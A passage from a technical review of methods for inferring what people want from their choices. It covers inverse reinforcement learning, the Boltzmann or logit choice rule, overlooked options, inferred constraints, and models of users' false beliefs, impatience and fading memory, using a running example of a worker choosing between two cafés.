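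They tested this on simulated agents, with ten observations per agent and 25 combinations of problem size. When the records were noisy, their method had a lower suboptimality loss on new data than a leading rival method at every size, and it usually made slightly better predictions. When the agents were boundedly rational, its loss was again lower at every size (0.12 against 0.17 at the largest), but the rival method almost always predicted the agents' decisions slightly better.

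The second result is weak support for modelling bounded rationality this way. The method minimises a version of the loss by which it was judged best, and it was given the true δ, which Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues admit is unlikely to be known in practice. Gupta and Zhang also cite a proof by Aswani and colleagues that estimates based on losses of this general kind can be statistically inconsistent, meaning that they may not approach the truth even with unlimited data. In all these tests, the observer also knew exactly what the agents could do.

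### Options the user never noticed

A person can fail to choose an option because it never crossed their mind. Economists and marketers call the options that someone actually weighs their consideration set, and it may be much smaller than the set they could afford and reach. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet next to it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

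Even a small chance that the user didn't know about an option can greatly weaken the evidence from their choices. Suppose a new employee goes to the near café ten days running, and that someone who knows about both cafés picks their favourite with probability 0.8. If the observer is sure that the employee knows about both, the ten choices favour "likes near" by 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million to one. Now suppose there is a 10% chance, whatever the employee's tastes, that they have never noticed the far café. The probability of the ten choices is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.197, if they would prefer the near café, and almost exactly 0.1 if they would prefer the far one, so the choices favour "likes near" by only about two to one.

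More days of the same make things worse. After 20 days at the near café, the odds are only 1.1 to 1, because someone who knew about both cafés would probably have tried the other by then. Telling the employee about the far café would be far more informative than watching them for another month. (The fall depends on assuming that people pick their second choice one time in five, so it also depends on the choice rule.)

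Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who picks the best route from one set of options and a robot that assumes the person chose from a different set. The routes crossed grids containing lava, which the person wanted to avoid. If the person picks a route outside the robot's assumed set, the robot can detect the error immediately, so they studied only cases in which the chosen route was in both sets. They sorted these cases by whether the best option was available to the person and by how the two sets overlapped. The median harm was zero in every category, since the robot usually made the same plan it would have made with the correct set.

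The average harm was by far the worst when the robot's list included the best route but the person couldn't take it, and the person also had options that the robot didn't know about. In one example, the person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter or had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked long routes and lava, the opposite of the truth.

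They suggest erring towards a long list of options, which makes this worst case less likely. That seems sensible for options the robot might have overlooked, but the peanut mistake came from a list that was too long. They also acknowledge that they drew most of the option sets at random, whereas people don't overlook options at random. I would therefore assign a probability to the user having noticed each option, as in the calculation above, instead of choosing one list.

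### Inferring the constraints themselves

Sometimes the observer knows what the user wants but not what is stopping them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known reward and look for the prohibitions that best explain the routes people take. Their model applies the Boltzmann rule to whole routes but gives forbidden routes zero probability.

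Forbidding some routes makes the remaining ones more probable. If the forbidden routes had a total probability of m under the model, each remaining route becomes 1/(1 − m) times as probable. For example, if the model assigns a 20% chance to the worker visiting the far café on any given day, and the worker doesn't go once in ten days, adding the rule "the far café is off limits" makes that record 1.25<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.3, times as probable. If the daily chance were only 2%, the factor would be about 1.2, because ten days without a visit would already be likely without the rule.

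Taken to its limit, this reasoning would forbid everything the user hasn't done yet. Scobee and Sastry avoid that by adding one simple prohibition at a time, each time choosing the one that rules out the largest share of the expected behaviour, and stopping when the next would barely improve the fit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a version that explicitly penalises the number of constraints. Either way, the modeller has to decide how much improvement justifies another prohibition.

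Scobee and Sastry tried the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method found an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the blocked squares and marked three clear ones as blocked. The reward came from earlier walks across the same space without the obstacle, and few observers of everyday choices have comparable data. The method also requires that nobody ever breaks the rule, because a single violation would rule out that constraint.

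### Forbidden or merely disliked

An observer who doesn't know the user's reward can explain an option the user never takes by either a prohibition or a strong dislike. Under the Boltzmann rule, a prohibited option has probability zero, and an option the user dislikes enough has a probability close to zero. If the worker values the far café 10 units less than the near one, and beta is 1, they would go there about once in 22,000 lunches. After 1,000 lunches without a visit, or roughly four years, the evidence favours "forbidden" over "disliked" by only about 1.05 to 1. A visit would rule out the prohibition, but a sufficiently strong dislike could explain any number of lunches without one.

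The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose the worker uses a wheelchair and the far café has a step at the door. A model that treats the worker's absence as dislike will predict that they stay away even after the café installs a ramp, and an assistant relying on that model would never mention the ramp.

Changing the incentives can help separate the two explanations. A large enough discount should overcome a dislike of the food, but it won't help a wheelchair user get up a step. Rules are less clear-cut. Scobee and Sastry treat a speed limit as the same kind of constraint as the limits of a car's engine, yet a driver rushing someone to hospital may break the speed limit but can't exceed the engine's power. The speed limit discourages that driver from speeding without making it impossible, so a modeller who treats it as absolute will miss how much the driver wanted to arrive.

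## Choosing a rule for imperfect choice

After listing the user's options, a modeller must decide how likely the user was to choose each one under each candidate objective. The simplest rule, that people always take the best option available, rules out any strict preference when someone chooses differently in the same situation. A worker who followed this rule and preferred one café would go there on all ten days, so a record of eight lunches at the near café and two at the far one has probability zero whichever café the worker prefers. The rule allows that record only if the worker is exactly indifferent, and indifference would fit any record.

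More data would not help. If a worker with a strong preference for the near café ate there 999 times and wandered into the far café once, the true objective would still end up with probability zero and stay there, whatever the worker did later. Rawat and Rust call this problem "statistical degeneracy". Early inverse reinforcement learning methods avoided it by looking for the reward under which the observed behaviour beat every alternative by the widest margin. According to Rawat and Rust, the computer scientist Brian Ziebart and his colleagues objected that real behaviour is noisy and sometimes poor, so it often won't beat every alternative.

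A modeller could instead assume that the user picks the wrong option a fixed 10% of the time. This removes the zero probabilities, but it makes a ruinous mistake as likely as a trivial one.

### The Boltzmann rule

Under the Boltzmann rule, worse mistakes are rarer:

P(option) = exp(beta × value of the option) / Σ exp(beta × value of each available option)

The sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. If beta is 0, the user chooses at random, and as beta grows the user comes closer to always choosing the best option. Economists call the formula the multinomial logit, and computer scientists call it the softmax. With two options, only the gap between their values matters, because the odds of choosing the better one are exp(beta × gap). If beta is 1, the user picks the better option 73% of the time when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 99.3% when it is 5.

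The best fit to the ten lunches is an 80% chance of choosing the near café each day, or odds of 4 to 1. If beta is 1, the value gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. If beta is 2, the gap is about 0.69, half as large, and the fit is equally good. The choices determine only the product of beta and the gap, so a careful user with a mild preference can make the same choices as a careless user with a strong one. Modellers usually fix beta for this reason. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets it to 1 and expresses all rewards in the resulting units.

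A price change can supply more meaningful units. Suppose the far café takes £2 off the price of lunch and the worker starts visiting both cafés equally often. If nothing else has changed, lunch at the near café was worth £2 more to them before the discount, and beta is (ln 4) / 2, or about 0.69 per pound.

The value of beta also affects how confident the modeller should be. Suppose the two candidate objectives are "near is better by 1" and "far is better by 1". If beta is 1, each near lunch multiplies the odds in favour of the first by e, and each far lunch divides them by e. Eight near lunches and two far ones give odds of e<sup>6</sup>, or about 403 to 1. (The earlier figure of 4,096 to 1 assumed that the worker picks their favourite 80% of the time instead of 73%.) The same lunches give odds of about 20 to 1 if beta is 0.5, and about 163,000 to 1 if beta is 2. A modeller who overestimates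 how reliably people choose what they prefer will be far too sure of what they want.

### Where the formula comes from

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the rule in 1959 by assuming independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is available (Train, *Logit*, 2012). If the worker picks the near café four times as often as the far one, the ratio should stay at four to one after a third café opens. It follows that each option has a positive strength, and that its probability is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths (Decision Science News, obituary of Luce). Any positive strength can be written as exp(beta × value), which gives the Boltzmann rule.

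On this derivation, however, "value" means only the logarithm of how often someone picks something. Luce's assumption is also hard to check directly. According to *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, Luce's result requires data on choices from every possible set of options, which most experiments and surveys can't collect.

The economist Daniel McFadden provided a link to what people want in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). In his approach, the user always takes the best option, but each option's value includes a part that the observer can't see, such as a craving for soup. Let the near and far cafés have average values of n and f, and add a random shock to each for the unseen part. *Discrete Choice Modeling*, a set of lecture slides, lists the assumptions that the shocks are independent, have the same variance and follow a Gumbel distribution,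 in which the probability that a shock is below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

Suppose the near café's total value today is u. The worker goes there if the far café's total is lower. The two ingredients are:

- The density of the near café's total at u, which is exp(−(u − n)) × exp(−exp(−(u − n))).
- The probability that the far café's total is below u, which is exp(−exp(−(u − f))).

Their product simplifies to e<sup>n</sup> × e<sup>−u</sup> × exp(−(e<sup>n</sup> + e<sup>f</sup>) × e<sup>−u</sup>). To get the probability of choosing the near café, integrate this over every possible u. Substituting t = e<sup>−u</sup> turns the calculation into a standard integral:

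P(near) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> e<sup>n</sup> × exp(−(e<sup>n</sup> + e<sup>f</sup>) × t) dt = e<sup>n</sup> / (e<sup>n</sup> + e<sup>f</sup>)

This is the Boltzmann rule with beta at 1. A third café would add its own exponential to the denominator. Larger shocks make choices less predictable, which means a smaller beta. *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance of each shock as π² / (6 × beta²). If beta is 1, the standard deviation of a shock is about 1.28, nearly as large as the gap of 1.39 between the two cafés.

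The Boltzmann rule can also be derived from the observer's ignorance. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. Ziebart and his colleagues considered all the policies that match certain averages in the record, such as the average number of visits to each café, and chose the one with the highest entropy, because it requires the fewest assumptions beyond those averages. That policy follows the Boltzmann rule. This argument is about what the observer should assume, not about how people make decisions.

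The formula can also describe someone for whom deciding takes effort. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) model people who weigh the value of an outcome against the effort of making their choices less random, with randomness measured by entropy. In the simplest version, with two cafés, the worker goes to the near one with probability p, chosen to maximise p × gap + entropy / beta. At the maximum, beta × gap equals ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the Boltzmann rule again. Rawat and Rust also describe a result by Matějka and McKay (2015), in which learning about the options before choosing takes effort and the best amount of learning leads to the same formula. That result covers a single choice. Extending it to a sequence would require tracking what the person has learned so far.

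### Whether the noise is a mistake

These derivations give the same probabilities, but the two lunches at the far café were good choices if shocks explain them, and mistakes if the worker didn't think choosing more carefully was worth the effort. The difference matters to an assistant that could book the near café every day. Let the near café be worth 1.39 and the far one 0, with beta at 1. If the far lunches were mistakes, the worker currently gets 0.8 × 1.39, or about 1.11 a day, and the assistant would raise this to 1.39. If the worker was responding to shocks that average zero, they currently get ln(4 + 1), or about 1.61 a day, because they go to the far café on days when it suits them better, and the assistant would reduce this to 1.39.

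The difference between 1.61 and 1.11 is 0.50, which is the entropy of an 80–20 split. Rawat and Rust show that, in general, the entropy term in one account equals the average hidden benefit in the other. They doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake, which is a reason to prefer the account based on shocks. But we can't tell from choices alone which account is right, and real users probably both have cravings and make mistakes.

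### Choices that lead to further choices

A walk to lunch involves several decisions, and the value of each turn depends on the turns that follow. For this case Rawat and Rust give a sequential version of the rule, called the soft Bellman equation. Let s be the present state, a an action, s′ the next state, r the reward and γ the discount factor:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

V(s) = (1/beta) × ln Σ exp(beta × Q(s, a))

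P(a | s) = exp(beta × (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

Q is the value of taking an action now and continuing from there, and V is the value of being in a state before the shocks are known. The ordinary Bellman equation, which describes a perfect maximiser, sets V to the largest Q instead of using the logarithm of a sum. The two versions converge as beta grows. Since V appears on both sides, a computer solves for it by starting from a guess and applying the equations repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the error by at most γ.

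Suppose the worker reaches a corner with one café to the left and a square with two cafés to the right, and each café is worth 5. With beta at 1 and no discounting, the square is worth ln(2 × e<sup>5</sup>), or about 5.69, because two cafés give a better chance that one suits the worker that day. The worker turns right two times in three and visits all three cafés equally often.

Ramachandran and Amir's earlier method applies the Boltzmann rule to the ordinary Q values instead. Both turns are then worth 5, so the café on the left gets half the visits and each café in the square gets a quarter. Rawat and Rust call this "label bias", since a route gets more probability merely because it has fewer branches. They also consider the method inconsistent, because it assumes that the user makes errors now but plans as if they will make none later.

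The field of dynamic discrete choice arose in the 1980s, and in 1987 the economist John Rust extended McFadden's model to sequences of decisions. In 2010, Ziebart and his colleagues derived almost the same model from the principle of maximum entropy. Van der Laan and colleagues note that both reduce to McFadden's original model when there is no future to consider.

Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood leads to the same condition from which the entropy argument starts, that the model's averages match those in the data. The modeller guesses a reward, solves the soft Bellman equation, calculates how often a user following the model would visit each state and take each action, and adjusts the reward until the averages match. For the ten lunches, they match when the gap is ln 4, where the model predicts eight visits to the near café.

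The match between the two fields depends on strong assumptions. One is that the shocks are independent from one decision to the next, so a worker who stops wanting soup for a week violates the model. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that economists make this assumption largely to keep the computation manageable.

### Routes in Google Maps

The Google Maps study, with 110 million trips, is the largest application Rawat and Rust describe. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters. They compared it with a hand-built rule that picked the route with the shortest predicted travel time after adding penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. A recommended route counted as correct only if it exactly matched the route the person took.

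By that measure, accuracy for driving worldwide rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, the reported 16% improvement. The 24% improvement is for mopeds and scooters, for which accuracy rose from about 45% to 56%, but it was measured in only nine test areas because worldwide data were unavailable. The overlap between recommended and actual driving routes rose by less, from 69% to 72%. So "better routes" means routes closer to the ones people took, and even the best model exactly matched only about half of the drives. Neither accuracy nor overlap measures whether people were better off. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, some of whom were presumably following its existing advice.

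Most of the parameters are adjustments to individual stretches of road, and some of them have little to do with drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used it anyway, and the model learned a large bonus for that stretch, which cancelled the error. This improves the recommendations, but the bonus doesn't show that drivers especially like that road. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learned rewards won't reflect what users truly prefer.

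The study also compared choice rules. These are the results for driving in the nine test areas, using the same detailed type of reward function each time:

| Choice rule | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Best route, fitted by margins | 46.8% |
| Boltzmann rule with ordinary Q values | 49.9% |
| Soft Bellman equation throughout | 50.1% |
| Soft for ten steps, then the best route | 50.3% |

Allowing for noise improved accuracy by about three percentage points, while the choice between noisy rules hardly mattered. The reward function mattered more. With a simple linear one, the best rule matched only 45.5% of routes. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the ten-step version did best because people consider many nearby alternatives and only approximate what lies beyond. That is plausible, but the version led by only 0.2 points, which is weak evidence about how people plan.

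### Mistakes that depend on difficulty

Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of an error depends only on how much worse the chosen option is, but in practice it also depends on how hard the best option is to find. Suppose one phone contract costs £5 a month less than another. If both prices are on a poster, almost everyone will pick the cheaper contract. If the difference is spread across twelve pages of fees, many people will pick the more expensive one. A modeller who estimated beta from the choices made with the poster would conclude that the people reading the twelve pages hardly care about £5.

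A modeller could use a lower beta for harder choices, but this requires an independent measure of difficulty, such as how well people choose when the objective is known. Without one, the modeller could set a separate beta for every situation and explain away any choice.

Repeated errors cause a worse problem. Suppose someone misreads the fees once, picks the more expensive contract and renews it every month. If beta times the gap is 1, ten renewals multiply the odds that the person prefers the more expensive contract by e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, because the modeller has counted one misreading as ten independent pieces of evidence. A false belief about the far café's opening hours would distort the lunch record in the same way. Rawat and Rust say there is relatively little work on adapting either field to people with bounded rationality, or on distinguishing an inability to find the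 best option from a mistaken belief.

The modeller must also decide which value to use in the Boltzmann rule. Most earlier work had used the total reward within each sequence of behaviour. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied people comparing pairs of short sequences in a simple grid world. They found that regret, which is how far the decisions in a sequence fell short of the best possible ones, predicted people's preferences better than total reward did.

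They illustrate the difference with two clips of a car. In one, the car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total reward, since nothing bad has happened, but most people would presumably prefer the second. A model based on total reward would have to treat that preference as noise.

### Red buses and blue buses

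The Boltzmann rule also gives the wrong probabilities when some options are nearly identical. *Discussion of modeling assumptions* and Bierlaire's *Nested logit* both use the standard example of a traveller who can go by car or by bus. Suppose the two are equally attractive, so each has a probability of one half. If half the buses are then painted blue and the modeller lists red and blue buses as separate options, the rule gives each of the three options a probability of one third, and the car's share falls from 50% to 33%. A traveller who doesn't care about colour would still drive half the time.

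This happens because the derivation from random shocks assumes the shocks are independent. But whatever puts someone off the red bus today, such as heavy traffic in the bus lane, will also put them off the blue one.

The same problem distorts the objective that an observer infers from choices. Suppose the near café has two counters, and the worker split eight lunches there evenly between them. A modeller who treats the counters as separate options sees four lunches at each and two at the far café. The estimated gap falls from ln 4 (1.39) to ln 2 (0.69), although the worker did nothing differently. Similarly, for the worker at the corner, turning right two times in three makes sense if the cafés in the square are really different, but not if they are two doors into the same one.

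Bierlaire groups similar options, so that the traveller first chooses between car and bus, then chooses the colour. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, instead let the shocks to similar options be correlated. They call the logit's independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". Both remedies require the modeller to know or estimate which options resemble one another.

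### Why the rule is still the usual choice

Despite these problems, Train describes the logit as by far the easiest and most widely used model of discrete choice. Its probabilities have an exact formula, whereas normally distributed shocks require heavy computation. The logit probabilities also change smoothly with the objective, so a computer can improve an estimate step by step. No finite objective gets a probability of zero, so one odd lunch choice can't rule out the user's true objective. The Google Maps comparison also suggests that allowing for some noise can improve predictions even if it isn't quite the right kind of noise.

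A good fit to past choices is weak support for the rule, however. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the rule can reproduce any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. With beta at 1, this can be done by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. For the ten lunches, rewards of ln 0.8 for the near café and ln 0.2 for the far one fit perfectly, whether the worker was pursuing a preference, following a habit or flipping a weighted coin. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) had already warned that people could misuse the logit by applying it without any theory of choice.

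Changing the options is a more demanding test. Suppose a sandwich shop opens beside the near café. If the rule is right, the worker will still choose the near café four times as often as the far one. If the sandwiches mostly replace lunches at the near café, that ratio will fall, and the modeller will need to group the shop and the near café before inferring what the worker likes.

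## Modelling what the user believes and remembers

A false belief biases a user's choices in the same direction for as long as it lasts, unlike the random shocks behind the Boltzmann rule. A user who acts well on a false belief can therefore make the same choices as a well-informed user with a different objective.

### The café that was open all along

Take two explanations of the ten lunches, with beta at 1. In the first, the near café is better by 1 and the worker knows that both cafés are open, so they choose the near one with probability 0.731. In the second, the far café is better by 1, but on 80% of days the worker wrongly thinks it is closed and goes to the near one. On the other days they know it is open and still end up at the near café with probability 0.269. Overall,

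P(near) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.269 ≈ 0.854

The probability of eight near lunches and two far ones is about 0.00590 under the first explanation and 0.00604 under the second, a ratio of about 1.02 to 1 in favour of the second. The earlier ratio of 403 to 1 in favour of "likes near" compared two informed workers, and that advantage disappears once the observer allows for a misinformed one.

The observer might reply that few people are wrong about a café 80% of the time. If the observer starts out thinking the first explanation is 20 times as likely as the second, it will still be almost 20 times as likely after the ten lunches, but that confidence comes entirely from the prior.

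Observing more lunches helps only if the two explanations predict different rates of near lunches. Here they predict near lunches on 73% and 85% of days, so about 100 lunches would typically bring the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of the true explanation. If the worker were mistaken on 63% of days instead of 80%, both explanations would predict 73%, and no number of lunches could show which is true.

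Telling the worker that the far café is open works much faster:

| Explanation | P(near) before the message | P(near) after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Likes near, informed | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Likes far, often thinks it is closed | 0.854 | 0.269 |

After the message, both explanations describe an informed worker, so the earlier calculation applies. If the worker has eight near lunches and two far ones in the next ten days, those lunches favour "likes near" by 403 to 1 again. If they have three near lunches and seven far ones, the new lunches favour "likes far" by e<sup>4</sup>, or about 55 to 1.

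This assumes that the message only corrects the belief. A worker who took it as a recommendation might go to the far café once or twice out of politeness, and one who forgot it might soon return to the near café.

### Choosing on the basis of a belief

To include beliefs, modellers usually replace the Markov decision process with a partially observable one. The user can't see the true state of the world and acts on a belief state, which gives a probability to each state the world might be in. After each action and observation, a user who reasons correctly updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

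new belief in s′ ∝ P(observation | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, action) × old belief in s

The sum predicts how the world has changed since the last update, and the first factor corrects that prediction using what the user has just observed.

Uncertainty can change a choice even when no belief is completely wrong. Suppose lunch is worth 5 at the near café and 6 at the far one, and that finding the far café locked leaves time only for a sandwich worth 2. If the worker thinks the far café is open with probability b, going there is worth 6b + 2(1 − b), or 2 + 4b, which is more than 5 only if b is above 75%. A worker who prefers the far café but is only 50% sure that it's open should go to the near one. If they then see a colleague carrying a paper bag from the far café, which is four times as likely when it's open, b rises to 80% and they should go there, but an observer who missed the bag wouldn't know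 why they changed their mind.

The observer may therefore not know the user's objective or starting belief, or what the user has seen since. Rawat and Rust describe Bayesian theory of mind, a branch of cognitive science in which an observer infers someone's goals and possibly false beliefs together. The models that follow make this inference manageable by assuming the observer already knows some of these things.

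### False beliefs and temptation

Evans and colleagues' model is given a map and the route a character takes to lunch. It infers how much the character values each restaurant, which restaurants they think are open, how noisy their choices are, and whether they are impatient in a way that makes them abandon their own plans.

The impatience takes the form of hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of an outcome by 1 / (1 + kd), where d is the delay and k is the strength of the impatience. If k is 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person choosing between that and $100 now takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth 100 / 31 = $3.23 and 110 / 32 = $3.44, so the same person prefers the larger one, but switches to the smaller one on the thirtieth day. A constant discount factor can't produce this reversal, because postponing both payments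 shrinks their values in the same proportion.

Suppose the two cafés are on the same street, three and five minutes from the office, and lunch is worth 5 at the near one and 9 at the far one. If k is 1 per minute, the lunches are worth 1.25 and 1.5 from the worker's desk, so the worker sets out for the far café. At the door of the near café, lunch there is worth 5 and lunch at the far café, two minutes away, is worth 3, so the worker goes in.

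Evans and colleagues call this kind of person naive, because they didn't foresee the change. A sophisticated person would know that taking the main street means eating at the near café. If a side street avoids it and reaches the far café in six minutes, lunch there is worth 9 / 7, or about 1.29, slightly more than 1.25, so they always take the side street. The naive person has the same objective and the same impatience but always eats at the near café.

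In the equations, the two planners differ only in how they predict their own later choices. The naive planner assumes that their future self will weigh options by their delay from today. The sophisticated planner resets the delay to zero at each future step, which matches how they will actually choose then.

A person's route can reveal preferences that their destination alone does not. One of the characters, Alice, takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café but turns off into a donut shop on the way, although another branch of the same chain was closer to her starting point. If she had simply wanted a donut, she would have gone to the closer branch. Under the model, either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut, but not by enough to walk past the donut shop.

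Beliefs and tastes also constrain each other. Another character, Beth, takes a longer route to the vegetarian café that leads past a closed noodle shop. If she thought the shop was open, the best explanation is that she wanted noodles. If she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence of how much she likes them. The model keeps both possibilities, and also a third, that she took the longer route to avoid the donuts.

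Evans and colleagues also compared the model with human judges on these two routes. In one experiment, 120 people rated four explanations of a character's new trip. They knew that the character had accurate information and had already seen the character choose the vegetarian café twice. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's.

In the other experiment, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, with no background information. The three leading types of explanation were the same for the model and the participants. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation for both. In the model, temptation fits these routes only if the restaurants' values fall within a narrow range.

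The model reproduces people's explanations, including how those explanations change when people know more about the character, but agreement with human judges is a weak test.

### Wrong beliefs about how a device responds

People can also be wrong about what their own actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, give the example of a driver who brakes on an icy road, expecting to stop, but skids. An observer who assumed that the driver understood ice would have to conclude that they meant to skid. Similarly, people who give a robot feedback on its behaviour can mislead it about what they want if they misunderstand how the robot works (Gong and Zhang, 2020, *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*).

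Reddy and colleagues assume that the observer knows how the device really works, and they infer how the user thinks it works. They start from the soft Bellman equation but replace the true transition probabilities with the ones the user believes in:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P<sub>user</sub>(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the transition probabilities P are known and the reward r is unknown. Here, the observer first watches the user perform tasks with a known reward and estimates P<sub>user</sub>, the transition probabilities the user believes in. The method fits P<sub>user</sub> and the action values Q together, making the user's actions probable while penalising departures from the Bellman equation. The observer can then hold P<sub>user</sub> fixed and infer the reward in new tasks.

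A single known task isn't enough to infer what the user believes, because any action makes sense for someone who believes that every button leads to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets, since the same beliefs have to explain the user's behaviour in all of them. They can also assume that whatever the user expects a button to do is something that another button would really do.

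An observer of the office worker could create a known task by offering £50 for having lunch at the far café. A worker who wants the money and still goes to the near café probably thinks the far one is closed. The observer can then take that belief into account when inferring from ordinary lunches what the worker likes.

An experiment with simulated users on a 7 × 7 grid tested whether this helps to recover objectives. The users' buttons were scrambled, so that the one they thought would move them left might move them down. A standard method failed to learn the users' rewards when it assumed that they understood the buttons, but it learned the rewards accurately when it used the beliefs estimated from the known tasks. Estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

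Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied to balance out the effects of practice. Their unassisted play would have made most sense in a slower game with weaker forces. The assistant used this slower game to work out where the player expected each action to take the craft, then fired whichever thruster would actually bring it closest to that point.

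With assistance, players made significantly more successful landings and crashed significantly less often. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Nobody can observe the players' beliefs directly, so Reddy and colleagues take these improvements as a reason for confidence in the inferred beliefs.

The improvements are good evidence that the assistance helped, but weaker evidence that the players had false beliefs. Someone who understood the game perfectly but reacted slowly might also play as if it were running at a lower speed. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would probably make the game easier for anyone, and the study had no condition that only slowed the game. The players' objective was also known throughout, so the study didn't test whether the method can infer what a real person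 wants.

### Inferring rewards and beliefs together

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they study animals, which can't report what they believe and may not want what the experimenter assumes. *Inverse rational control* is a method for inferring both what an animal believes and what it wants. In *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020) assume that an animal does what is best given its own understanding of the task and its subjective rewards. Pitkow, one of the method's developers, describes a demonstration in which an artificial neural network trained to forage stood in for the animal.

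*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to continuous movement and calls such behaviour "rational but not optimal". It distinguishes the true parameters of the world, φ, from the parameters of the animal's internal model, θ, which describe how the animal thinks the world works, how noisy its senses are and what it finds rewarding. The experimenter knows φ and sees the state of the world and the animal's actions, but doesn't know θ and can't see the animal's noisy observations or its beliefs.

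In their test task, a "firefly" flashes briefly on the ground in a virtual world, and the animal has to steer to where it was and stop. There are no landmarks, so the animal must estimate its position from the apparent motion of the ground. If it stops short, it may think it has arrived, or it may not consider the reward worth further effort. The method chooses between such explanations in three stages:

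1. Before looking at any behaviour, train one neural network to act well under every value of θ in the chosen range, with θ as one of its inputs.
2. Start with a guess at θ, and sample many sequences of observations and beliefs that the animal could have had, given the path it took.
3. Adjust θ to make the sampled observations and the actual actions more probable, draw new samples and repeat.

The first stage saves time because the computer doesn't have to solve the whole planning problem again for each new guess. The third maximises the sum, over time steps and samples, of

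ln P(observation | state, θ) + ln P(action | belief, θ)

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents whose θ they had set, and the estimates closely matched the true values. This shows the calculation works when its assumptions hold. They planned to apply the method to real animals.

In an earlier paper with the same title, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) acknowledge how much depends on those assumptions. They say that inferring rewards and a model of the world together is in general ill-posed, meaning that the data alone don't determine the answer, and that a solution requires a tightly constrained model. They also point out that the best-fitting agent is always rational because the method considers only rational agents. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the real animal is rational, or that its true beliefs are among those the method can represent.

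The later paper *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) evaluates a related method on two human tasks as well as simulated ones. It reports that the method can separate a person's perceptual uncertainty from the costs they attach to actions. This is hard because a person may make a movement to get what they want, to find out more, or both.

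### Memories that fade

Kwon and colleagues assume that the user forgets nothing. Zhu and colleagues drop that assumption in a model based on computational rationality. In one of their examples, someone looking for a misplaced phone searches places that seem irrelevant because they no longer remember where they last used it.

The user in this model has a private copy of everything they have seen and done, which can change after the event. Let h̃<sub>t</sub> be the remembered history at time t, o<sub>t</sub> the latest observation and a<sub>t−1</sub> the latest action. The memory then evolves by

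h̃<sub>t</sub> ~ f<sub>θ</sub>(h̃<sub>t−1</sub>, o<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t−1</sub>)

The sign ~ means that the new memory is a random draw from the distribution on the right, and θ now stands for the cognitive bound, such as the rate of forgetting. The user's belief is the probability of each state given what they remember, P(s | h̃<sub>t</sub>), and they choose actions by the Boltzmann rule:

P(action) ∝ exp(beta × Q(belief, action; θ))

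The values Q depend on θ, so a user who is likely to forget something can plan for it.

A user with a perfect memory can update yesterday's belief using today's observation, without going back to earlier observations. This shortcut fails if old memories can change, because losing one also removes its effect on the belief. The model therefore recalculates the belief from the remembered history at every step.

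The observer sees what the user sees and does, but doesn't know what the user still remembers. The number of possible memories grows so quickly that an exact calculation soon becomes infeasible. Zhu and colleagues use a particle filter, which represents a probability distribution by a collection of weighted guesses, called particles. Theirs is nested. The outer particles are guesses at the rate of forgetting, and each has its own set of inner particles, which are guesses at what the user remembers. Each update has five steps:

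1. Pass every guessed memory through the memory model, using the forgetting rate it belongs to. Some of the guesses lose information at this point.
2. Work out what a user with each guessed memory would believe.
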